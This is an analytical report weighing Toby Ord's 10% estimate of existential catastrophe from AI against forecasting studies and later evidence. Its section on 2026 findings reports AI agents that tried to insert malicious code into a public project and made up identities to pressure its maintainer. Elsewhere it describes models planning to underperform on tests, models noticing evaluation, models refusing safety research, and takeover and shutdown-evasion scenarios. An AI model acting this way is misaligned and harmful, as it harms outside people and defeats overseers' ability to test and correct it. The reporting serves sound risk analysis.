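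Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks no correction is needed. He imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She reads Earth's geological record, finds a long history with few eruptions and no extinction, and reasonably concludes that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, has the same record. He could not have found an extinction in it, but what he should believe depends on his evidence, which is the same as Jill's.

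The factor of 5.5 accounts for only one of two effects that Thomas shows cancel out. If eruptions are common, survivors will see fewer than the real rate would suggest. But survivors don't start out knowing that eruptions are common, and their long survival is evidence against it. The observed frequency is therefore a fair guide to the real one. Thomas compares this to a man who flips a coin many times beside a dog that sometimes barks at heads but happens to stay quiet. Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about whether the coin is biased.

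Rose (2024) posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, and a reader, Trammell, illustrated the reply with a numerical example. Suppose you give even odds to a yearly extinction risk of 50% and a risk of zero. After one year of survival, your credence in the 50% risk should fall to one in three, just as it would if you were estimating the daily chance of rain and the first day had been dry. Someone who believes in the shadow would have to stay at one in two. Another reader, Lukas Finnveden, found that if there are other inhabited planets, a small difference can remain under one theory of how observers should reason about their place in the world. In his example, that theory gives 38.5% and its main rival gives 35.7%. Trammell doubted that even this difference should be called a shadow.

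Thomas's reply looks convincing. It means that years without a catastrophe after AGI would be ordinary evidence, with its strength set by the likelihood ratio, and that nobody can dismiss it merely because a catastrophe would have left no survivors to record it.

### No such record for a new technology

The argument from long survival works only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors did not face, and they name AGI as a possible one. Human-made risks can be far above the limits on natural risk without contradicting the survival record. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, even his lower figure implies a risk that year more than four times Snyder-Beattie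 and colleagues' most cautious limit.

Their formula also shows how little a short record can rule out. By the standard that gives one in 87,000 a year for natural hazards, the 81 years since the first atomic test rule out only rates above one catastrophe every 35 years. The years since Ord's book came out rule out only rates above one every three years, even assuming AI was already dangerous in 2020. Ruling out Ord's average of 0.105% a year would take about 2,200 years of exposure to the danger without a catastrophe (own arithmetic).

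Koehler asked Ord whether surviving so many natural disasters offers any comfort about human-made ones, and Ord thought it might offer a little. People have survived ice ages and large swings in climate, which may mean that they are tougher than they look, although it could also mean that few big asteroids happened to hit Earth. That toughness would probably help less against an AI trying to take control. Ord added that the lack of a similar record for human-made risks does not show that those risks are high.

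## Evidence that could move the estimate before 2100

Ord's one in ten is odds of 1 to 9. Lowering it to 1% would take evidence that is 11 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as it is if one is coming. Raising it to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 9 in the other direction, which is not large, since the post in the neighbour's letterbox had a ratio of 6. Ord's margin of error runs from 3% to 30%. Raising his estimate to 30% would take a ratio of only 3.9, and lowering it to 3% would take one of 3.6 in the other direction (own arithmetic).

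Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that estimates of large, uncertain risks could change the most in response to the least new evidence. His own figure was an average over a broad range, so he expected that it might move if people learned more and the range narrowed. People can learn a good deal about how AI is built and behaves decades before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen.

### Discovering a risk and changing it

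*The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord's talk on what had happened since his book, uses climate change to distinguish causal from evidential reasons why a risk estimate can fall. The causal change was that carbon emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, partly because people had acted to reduce them. The evidential change was that scientists had learned more about climate sensitivity, which is how much the world warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. When Ord wrote the book, the likely range was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of something higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. Extreme warming had been less likely all along, so this estimate fell without anyone having changed the climate.

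Both kinds of evidence count equally in a forecast of what will happen by 2120, but they have different implications for the estimate Ord made in 2020. If researchers find that AGI is easy to align, the danger was always smaller than he thought, although 20% may still have been a fair reading of the evidence he had. If AGI is very hard to align and a treaty stops anyone from building it, the treaty removed a real danger.

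Ord's estimate also includes the precautions he expects people to take, so precautions should change it only to the extent that they are surprising. Suppose the risk is 5% if governments limit AI development and 15% if they do not. Someone who gives limits an even chance starts with an estimate of 10% and lowers it to 5% when governments adopt them. Someone who was 90% sure of limits starts at 6% and lowers their estimate by only one point (own arithmetic, with invented numbers).

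### Agents and near misses

In March 2020 Ord said he would be much less worried if advanced AI turned out to be very unlike an agent, meaning a system that acts to bring about some goal, and nobody was able or willing to turn it into one. His comparison with humanity's rise to power would then fail, because a machine that only answers questions is nothing like a species. But he thought a system that chooses its answers so that they will be rated as accurate would keep many of the problems of agents, because it is still choosing actions for their consequences.

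For a few years the first half of this condition seemed to be coming true. When Ord was writing his book, the leading work on AGI involved game-playing agents such as AlphaGo, which learned to win however hard the opponent resisted. Language models, which learn by predicting text, then became the leading approach. Ord pointed out in 2024 that they are not inherently agents, so the main scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. They had also been trained on around a trillion words, including a huge number of human judgements about how people behave. He thought that getting information about human values into the machine was no longer the difficulty, but that making it care about them still was.

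Even then, Ord saw that people would probably build powerful agents out of language models. He hoped that developers might first make a safe AGI that was not an agent and use it to help control the others, or that governments might outlaw advanced agents. By 2026 developers had built the agents and companies were using them in their own work, so the second half of Ord's condition has failed. The remaining good news is that these agents, unlike AlphaGo, start with detailed knowledge of what people value.

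The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to be reassured by a similar idea. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls arguing in January 2025 that an AI could not want to kill anyone unless it had wants. He now thinks his old objections are among the first that come to mind and already have well-known replies. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.

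Ord also expected in 2020 that near misses would make people take the risks more seriously. Covid tested this within weeks, though for a different danger. In his 2024 talk he said that people had united against the virus for a few months before dividing along the usual national and political lines. Spending on defences against future pandemics was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. The first widely noticed AI scare came in 2023, when a Microsoft chatbot threatened a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord thought it was imitating a vengeful character rather than seeking revenge. Politicians gave AI much more attention that year, though mostly because the new models were so capable. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety.

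A near miss should push the estimate both ways, since it is evidence that AI is dangerous but may also prompt people to make it safer. Ord's 10% already assumes that people will respond. A near miss that everyone ignored would therefore be the strongest reason to raise his estimate, which should then move towards the 20% or so it would be without extra precautions.

### Asking sceptics and worried forecasters in advance

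After an event, people can easily decide that they had expected it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, avoided this problem by asking people beforehand what they expected. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full account of the 22-person study whose definition of catastrophe required a collapse lasting a million years.

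Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who had earlier put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions. The other eleven participants were safety researchers and generalists worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. The two groups argued online and in video calls for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

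Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but hardly anyone was persuaded. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their figures. Three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI, so in Ord's terms they thought people had changed the risk.

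Participants and researchers also thought of about 250 possible "cruxes", events by 2030 that might change someone's estimate. For the most promising ones, participants forecast how likely the event was and what their estimate of an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. These are some of the medians:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: worried | Risk estimate if it happens: sceptics (from 0.1%) | Risk estimate if it happens: worried (from 25%) |
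|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
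| International agreements enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | 3% | 5% | 0.09% | 9% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.1% | 6% |

The figures imply only rough likelihood ratios, because each median can come from a different person. For a war between major powers, the ratio is about 2 in both groups, so they agree on the strength of that evidence and differ only in their starting estimates. For the evaluators' finding, the ratio is about 10 for the sceptics and 1 for the worried group. Ord's estimate would rise from 10% to 53% with the sceptics' ratio and stay at 10% with the worried group's (own arithmetic).

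For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning other superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the worried group. This is reasonable if those people would move only in response to good evidence, but each side would then mostly be waiting for its own authorities to move. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate in response to some often-discussed events, such as American economic growth averaging 4% a year or a US law requiring companies to test AI systems before release.

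The evaluators' finding did the most to bring the two sides together, but its effect was very small. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators report these abilities by the end of 2030, the sceptic would barely move and the worried participant would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. The gap would shrink only if no such report comes, in which case the worried participant would fall to 19.4%, leaving a gap of about 19 points. Weighting these outcomes by their chances gives an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 5% less than at the start. (The rounded inputs give 21.7, a slightly smaller reduction.)

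One reason for this is that 2030 is a long way from 2100. Another is that a coherent sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, so sceptics couldn't have expected to move much. Participants may also have imagined different events for the same question. When asked about an AI that resists being switched off, a worried participant may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines one that only technically fits the wording.

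Much of the disagreement was also about dates. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic would reject Ord's figure for the period to 2120 but could still agree with much of his argument.

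In the institute's second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the responses into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then said how much the answer to each would change their own estimates.

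The researchers scored each question by how much a forecaster expected to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn from being told whether AI causes extinction. The best question, which scored an average of 6.3%, asked whether by 2050 AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would respond ineffectually. The second-best, at 3.6%, asked whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. None of the ten popular questions that the researchers took from forecasting websites scored above 0.3%. Among questions ending in 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

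The exact scores mean little because they come from only eight forecasters, all fairly sceptical. But both studies looked for events that would settle the argument early, and neither found one. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, fears that there may not be one. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he gives about a 50% chance that AI more intelligent than people will kill everyone, and expects the basic disagreements to last until it is too late to change course.

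### What each kind of evidence would move

The arrival of AGI would settle the first of Ord's two guesses, but it would raise his estimate only from 10% to 20%, a likelihood ratio of 2.25, because he thinks AGI would usually turn out well. Someone who now gives AGI a 90% chance by 2120 and keeps Ord's conditional risk is already at 18% (own arithmetic). AGI's arrival would do little to settle the dispute in the 2023 study, where the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 and the worried group gave 88%. People may still disagree about whether AGI has arrived if a system is very good at some things and poor at others. The date could also affect Ord's second guess, since AGI in 2030 would leave much less time for alignment research than AGI in 2090. Further decades without AGI would lower the first guess, but only slowly.

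Years of safe operation after AGI would lower the conditional risk. How much depends on whether a dangerous system would have shown itself by then, and on what it had the opportunity to do. Ten years without an incident are weak evidence if the system needs human approval for every action. The evidence would be much stronger if the systems ran banks and power grids and nobody could easily switch them off, but people could get it only by taking the risk that worries Ord.

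An alignment method that people could check would also lower the conditional risk, but the two groups in the study disagreed about how much. Both gave a 5% chance that experts would agree on a solution in principle by 2030. For the worried group, that agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 16 against catastrophe, enough to lower Ord's estimate from 10% to below 1% (own arithmetic). For the sceptics the ratio was 1, meaning it would not change their estimate. Many of them already expected people to solve the problem, or thought that AI would find it too hard to kill everyone even if they didn't. A solution would also help only if developers used it. A language model that could never be made to describe violence would have reassured some worried participants, provided that researchers could explain why it never would. They cared more about the understanding of the model that this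 would require than about the violence itself.

Misaligned behaviour in systems already in use should usually raise the conditional risk. People disagree about how much a weak system's faults reveal about a much stronger one, and whether people would learn from them in time. Forecasts of existential catastrophe after two deadly AI disasters show how unsettled this is. The worried group's median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question. In a version on which they spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Perhaps on reflection they expected the disasters to frighten governments into acting, or perhaps the forecasts were noisy.

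Binding limits on development could reduce both of Ord's guesses, by preventing AGI or by giving researchers longer to prepare for it. A six-month international pause had a ratio of about 3.4 against catastrophe for the worried group, which would take Ord to about 3%, but only 1.1 for the sceptics (own arithmetic). The pause itself would hardly reduce the risk that much, so it would matter mainly as evidence that governments can agree on limits and enforce them. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a regulation might reduce the danger while its passage suggested that AI had developed in a worrying way. News of a law could therefore raise a forecaster's estimate even if they approved of it.

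### Three findings from 2026

On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), some of the agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no harm resulted.

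In October AISI published its investigation of one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In replays of the test, the model attacked just as often after AISI told it that the target was a real outsider. Yet when AISI asked it separately about such an attack, its answers often described the attack as harmful. This fits Ord's view that the difficulty is now making AI care about human values rather than teaching it about them.

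Someone who expected AGI to end in catastrophe would have thought an incident like this very likely to happen at some point, say 95%. Someone who expected AGI to go well might still have said 60%, since training often goes slightly wrong and AISI had removed some of the safeguards. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which raises Ord's estimate from 10% to 15%. But someone who thought harmless AI would hardly ever do such a thing, and put the chance at 20%, should use a ratio of nearly 5, which raises 10% to 35%. These probabilities are invented, and the arithmetic is this report's own. The incident should therefore matter most to people who were confident that it would not happen.

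It was also a small near miss, and it did get a response. AISI changed its testing rules and spoke of "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which weakens their better behaviour as evidence of better alignment.

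The second finding concerns a company's assessment of its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 report called the risk from misalignment low. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the 2025 report. Its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the danger from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The best question in the 2023 study involved evaluations by METR or a similar group.

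How far a rating of "low" should change Ord's estimate depends on the reason for it. If the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because almost everyone would expect such models before AGI, whether AGI later turns out to be safe or deadly. If the models could cause a catastrophe and their training reliably prevented it, the ratio would be well below 1. The change from "very low" to "low" is slightly worrying, but some increase was likely in either case as models became more capable.

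The third finding points towards a lower risk. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. Suppose the chance of seeing such good behaviour was 95% if AI is going to be safe, and 80% if only much more capable systems will be dangerous. The ratio is then about 1.2 against catastrophe, which lowers Ord's 10% to 8.6% (own arithmetic, with invented probabilities).

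A more direct test of Ord's argument would check whether models trained by reward come to pursue reward itself. Researchers could teach a model that its grader and its users want different things, then see whether later checkpoints side with the grader more often than earlier ones. If they did, that result would be very likely on Ord's account. It would be less likely, though hardly surprising, on the view that a model trained on human writing keeps human priorities throughout its training. Even a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of Ord's account might be too high. Thorstad's objection would also still stand, because a model that seeks high reward may be far from one that would disempower humanity to get it.

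Multiplying likelihood ratios like these together would be a mistake, because the incidents may share a cause. Three independent incidents with a ratio of 1.6 each would raise a 10% estimate to 31% (own arithmetic). But if all three happened because present training methods leave models somewhat misaligned, the first provides most of the evidence and the other two should add little.

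## What Ord has said about the number since 2020

In February 2024, in a talk called *The Precipice Revisited* at an effective altruism conference in California, Ord discussed how four of the biggest risks had changed since he finished *The Precipice*. He said the audience was probably wondering what his new numbers were, but he didn't give any, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and thought that "none of them have moved that far". He said only that climate risk had gone down and nuclear risk had gone up, while for pandemics and AI he saw many changes but no clear direction.

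### The verdict of 2024

Ord based his verdict on AI on three developments. The first was the rise of language models, whose effects he called "quite mixed". These models were less like agents and knew more about human values. They also seemed likely to change how fast AI improved. Ord thought their abilities might rise quickly to about the human level and then level off or climb more slowly, because they learn from text that people wrote. Yudkowsky had instead predicted that AI would pass quickly through the range of human ability, because nothing about that range is special. The drawback was that training language models took so much computing power that the once cautious and rather academic AI labs had come to depend on large companies that wanted products soon.

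He thought the second development, racing, was simply bad. OpenAI and DeepMind had competed for years, but in 2023 Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to challenge Google's search business, and Google merged its two AI labs in response. Ord feared that companies of this size, which he thought understood the danger less than the labs did, would rush releases and fight regulation. They could also make it harder for a lab to stop if it became alarmed by its own system.

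The third development was political, and Ord thought it was good. Within sixteen months the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and two founders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, urged governments to act on existential risk. Britain and the United States then each set up an AI safety institute.

Ord did not say how large any of these effects was, so his description fits an estimate of 7% or 15% as well as it fits the original 10%.

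### "I'm not sure"

In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Ord whether his one-in-ten estimate had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord said. He thought humanity had been lucky that the leading AI systems had learned from human writing and were not agents by default. Nobody had aimed for either feature for safety's sake; this just happened to be the easiest way to build capable AI. He weighed this luck against the race to build AI and signs that developers would cut corners to win.

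The same interview covered another possible piece of luck. Companies had begun to improve their models by letting them work longer on each question, as well as by training larger ones. A company pays for training once, but for the extra work every time someone uses the model. The first AI to match people might therefore cost $10,000 an hour to run instead of $1. Wiblin pointed out that a hostile system that expensive could not run enough copies to stage a rebellion, and that researchers could study it for years before it became cheap. Ord agreed, though he did not expect the price to stay high.

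He also spoke to The Trajectory, a podcast that covers the governance of AGI, about imitation learning and the limits of existing training methods.

By November 2025 some of the luck was running out. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Within Reason*, Ord said that developers were now adding reinforcement learning to models that had first learned from text. This was pushing the models past the human level in some kinds of coding and mathematics, which made the levelling off he had thought possible in 2024 less likely in those areas. It was also turning them back into agents, which he found "quite sad". He described tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI systems. In some, a model learned that it would not be released if it did too well, and its private reasoning then showed it planning to do badly.

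The host reminded Ord that his book had called AI the most speculative of the major risks. Ord replied that it was "certainly less speculative now", mainly because the heads of the top AI companies had signed a statement that their technology could cause human extinction. He still thought AI might stall before it acquired some missing part of intelligence, or alignment might be fairly easy. He called AI the greatest risk at the moment but gave no probability.

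A risk can become less speculative without becoming more likely, since better evidence could narrow the range of possibilities behind Ord's 10% and leave the average unchanged. The signed statement mostly shows that informed people take the danger seriously, so it is weak evidence about the size of the danger.

Ord then described four ways AI could bring disaster. Two of them, a takeover by an AI system and a gradual loss of wealth and power to AI workers, fit the "unaligned AI" row of his 2020 table. The other two, people using AI to seize power and terrorists using it to design a virus, fit better in other rows. He did not know which of the four was most dangerous. If he gave a new figure for the risk from AI, it might cover more than the old one, and nobody could compare the two without asking him what he had included.

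### A median of 2038

Ord has been much more forthcoming about dates. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, he forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, defining it loosely as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median date was 2038, and he gave about a one in five chance that it would come within five years. His 80% interval ran from three to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives before 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2126 or never.

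Ord chose such a wide interval mainly because experts from different fields kept disagreeing. A forecaster who chooses a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting powerful AI very soon, had an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050.

In July 2026 Ord repeated the median, and gave the interval a little less exactly, in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that people would deliberately prevent transformative AI from arriving by 2040, for example through a treaty. Some forecasters leave this out because they predict when people *could* build such a system, whereas Ord predicts when it will exist. His dates therefore allow for precautions, as his one-in-ten estimate did.

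He was fairly hopeful about such a treaty. He expected the United States and China to become more frightened of superintelligence as they came closer to building it, and he thought people gave up too quickly on ways to check compliance. He recalled that during the Cold War the two sides cut bombers in half and left the pieces on the runway for each other's spy planes to see.

Wiblin also asked whether AI that improves itself would cause an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI ability. Ord's first answer was "No", which he then softened to unlikely but credible. He thought AI research might still need major new ideas, and he had seen little evidence by that July that AI could supply them. But he thought even a shorter burst of progress could be dangerous:

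- AI abilities might speed up more than alignment research and regulation.
- A misaligned model could build its own aims into its successor.
- People would miss the intermediate stages from which they usually learn how to handle a technology.
- The leading company would pull further ahead, which would encourage racing and concentrate power.

Ord did think the current process of AI development, which involves thousands of human researchers, looked safer than the older scenario of a program rewriting itself overnight.

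The interview lasts nearly three hours and contains no estimate of existential risk. The closest Ord comes is a hypothetical, when he says that even a 1% chance of human extinction would mean 80 million deaths on average, more than in the Second World War. He was arguing that someone who is 99% sure AI is safe should still take enormous precautions, so the 1% does not belong in a list of his estimates.

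### What the new dates imply

In 2020 Ord gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a century, which put his median date at about 2120. His median for transformative AI is now 2038. The change matters for his one-in-ten estimate because the chance of AGI was one of its two factors.

His 2026 interval puts the chance of transformative AI within a century at about 90%. The window of his original forecast closes in 2120, six years before the interval ends, so the chance for that window is a little lower. If he kept the conditional risk at 20%, the product would be at most:

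0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

With a first guess just under 90%, that is between 17% and 18%. To keep the product at 10%, he would have to lower the conditional risk to a little over 11%:

0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11

The arithmetic here is this report's own, and Ord has not said that he made either change. Lowering the conditional risk from 20% to 11% means going from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 8. The good and bad news since 2020, taken together, would need a likelihood ratio of 2 against catastrophe.

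That is not an outlandish amount. Most models have absorbed a great deal of information about human values, and they also write out their reasoning in English, so people can look for signs of deception. In the July interview Ord compared this to manna from heaven, and he said that research could be the worst anyone had ever done if it made the reasoning unreadable and substantially increased ability. But the bad news is substantial too. It includes the racing, the return of agents and the new date. People will have had much less time to prepare if powerful AI arrives in 2038 than if it arrives in 2090, and the good news has to make up for that as well.

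The comparison is rough because the two milestones differ. In 2020 Ord asked about AI that surpasses people in almost every domain, which might still be unable to seize control. Transformative AI could do so by definition, so it has already passed one of the steps that Fodor thought unlikely. The risk once it exists should therefore be higher than the risk from AGI, if anything, and holding the total at 10% would take even more good news. But AGI may come sooner. In his essay Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below but find hard to locate once they are in the mist. He did not think existing systems had reached AGI, but he accepted that the question was open to debate. Someone who thinks they have should put the first guess at 100%, and a total of 10% then requires a conditional risk of 10%.

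Ord said in 2024 that the numbers had not moved far, in 2025 that he was not sure, and in 2026 that his median was 2038. These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. He may have changed his mind about the dates in between, or he may think that the good news and the earlier dates roughly cancel out. But his first guess has changed a lot, from even odds to about 9 to 1. If he still holds the one in ten, he must have become much more optimistic about what happens after AGI arrives, and he has never put a number on that.

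### Rounding to a factor of ten

Ord's explanation in 2024 was that a rounded number changes only when the underlying estimate moves a lot. On a scale of powers of ten, one in ten covers 3.2% to 31.6%, so an estimate of 18% would still round to it. Ord used a finer scale for engineered pandemics, which he put at one in 30. On a scale that includes one in 30 and one in three, 18% would still round to one in ten, but it would be just below the cutoff of 18.3% (own arithmetic).

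There is a good case for not revising such an estimate. A change from 10% to 12% would be tiny compared with Ord's margin of error, a factor of three either way, and people would read far too much into it. Ord's figure was mainly a way to show readers that AI is among the gravest dangers, unlike asteroids, and 7% or 18% would serve that purpose equally well.

Ord's estimate for nuclear war shows that a risk can rise without changing the rounded figure in his table. In his 2024 talk he listed three changes and called each a big deal: Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons was due to expire, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had pulled out. He concluded that the risk had gone up, but he gave no new figure to replace one in 1,000.

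The problem is worse for AI because the estimate is already so high. A tenfold increase would raise a risk of one in 1,000 to one in 100, but it would raise one in ten to certainty. Ord could report a smaller increase, such as to one in five, just as he gave one in six for the total risk, but anyone looking only for tenfold changes would miss it.

Rounding does the most damage when the rounded figure is used in the next calculation. Suppose that each year for five years brings new, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of catastrophe. One year's evidence would raise 10% to 14%, which rounds back to 10%. A forecaster who started every year from the rounded figure would still be at 10% after five years, although the combined evidence should have raised the estimate to 46%. If the forecaster kept the exact figure and rounded it only for publication, the exact figure would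 pass 18.3%, the dividing line on the finer scale, in the second year (own arithmetic).

Ord doesn't seem to be making this mistake. When Wiblin asked about the one in ten, Ord weighed the reasons on each side and said he did not know the net result, which is more informative than repeating the old number. He could be more informative still by giving a full probability distribution for the conditional risk, as he has for the dates. He and his critics disagree mostly about the conditional risk, and a distribution would show how much of his estimate comes from the worst cases.

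## Indirect tests of the estimate

Readers can already check some of the other statements in the chapter where Ord gives his 10% estimate, as well as some forecasts by people who make similar estimates. These checks don't score the 10% itself. Each result may bear on Ord's 50% chance of AGI, his 20% risk if AGI comes, or neither, and most results so far are evidence about the 50%.

### Other claims in the book

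Ord thought that sceptics and worried experts disagreed less than they seemed to. Those who played down the danger usually argued that AI would not match people for decades, and that regulating AI research immediately would be a great mistake. Ord replied that the worried experts accepted both points. They agreed that AGI was "decades, not years" away, and they typically asked for alignment research instead of regulation.

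The claim about dates was a fair summary of opinion in 2020, although the survey that Ord quotes in the same chapter gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025. It now looks less accurate as a forecast. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expected it within four years. In the most recent large survey of researchers they cite, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, 18 years after his book and a little short of "decades". Nobody can score the claim conclusively until AGI arrives, and perhaps not even then, because people disagree about what AGI is.

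The claim about regulation was reasonable when Ord made it and looks wrong now. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom let them publish their answers. Respondents could choose up to three fields that most needed a lot more resources. Advocacy, policy work and relations between the United States and China were among the most popular choices. Only 15% chose technical research on AI safety, which came tenth out of 14. Some may have thought that research already had enough money, so this was not a vote against it. By September, several executives had endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons, according to the Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026).

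Ord was more accurate about how developers would behave. He wrote that even people who put the risk at 10% might go ahead if they expected to reap most of the benefits. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 25% for the next few decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Anthropic still builds more capable models. Its staff may have better reasons than profit, such as fear that less careful rivals would otherwise lead, but Ord's point was only that awareness of the danger would not stop people.

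Koehler doubted the 20% figure because almost nobody wants the outcome and only people can bring it about. Her objection is weaker now that some of the people closest to the technology put the risk at least as high as Ord did and are still going ahead. It keeps some force because they might stop if the danger looked closer, and the executives who want to slow down are some evidence that they would.

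The result of grading a book this way depends on which sentences the grader chooses. A critic of Ord could quote the sentence about regulation, and an admirer could quote the one about developers. Ord also gave no probabilities for these claims, so nobody can say how much the failed ones should surprise him. It is fairer to ask many people for probabilities on a long list of questions fixed in advance.

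### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100. Roughly half the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They forecast alone at first, then debated in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, and later in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts, so that participants would try to change each other's minds.

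The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all people within five years. These were the median estimates for 2100, with the AI specialists answering for the specialists in the first two rows:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
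| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| A catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Both figures are well below Ord's 10%, but his estimate covers 20 more years and includes futures that people survive. How much including the latter matters depends on how often an AI takeover would kill nearly everyone. If that happened in about one in four takeovers, the rate Ryan Greenblatt gives, a 3% chance of extinction would imply about a 12% chance of existential catastrophe, slightly above Ord's estimate, and 0.38% would imply about 1.5% (own arithmetic). Few superforecasters would accept Greenblatt's ratio, so this shows only that the AI specialists may have roughly agreed with Ord.

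Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of debate, neither the superforecasters nor the AI specialists had materially changed the other side's mind. Two groups who respected each other's judgement should have moved closer together even without finding each other's arguments convincing, because a well-informed person's belief is itself evidence. Apparently the superforecasters gave little weight to the specialists' knowledge of AI, and the specialists gave little weight to the superforecasters' record.

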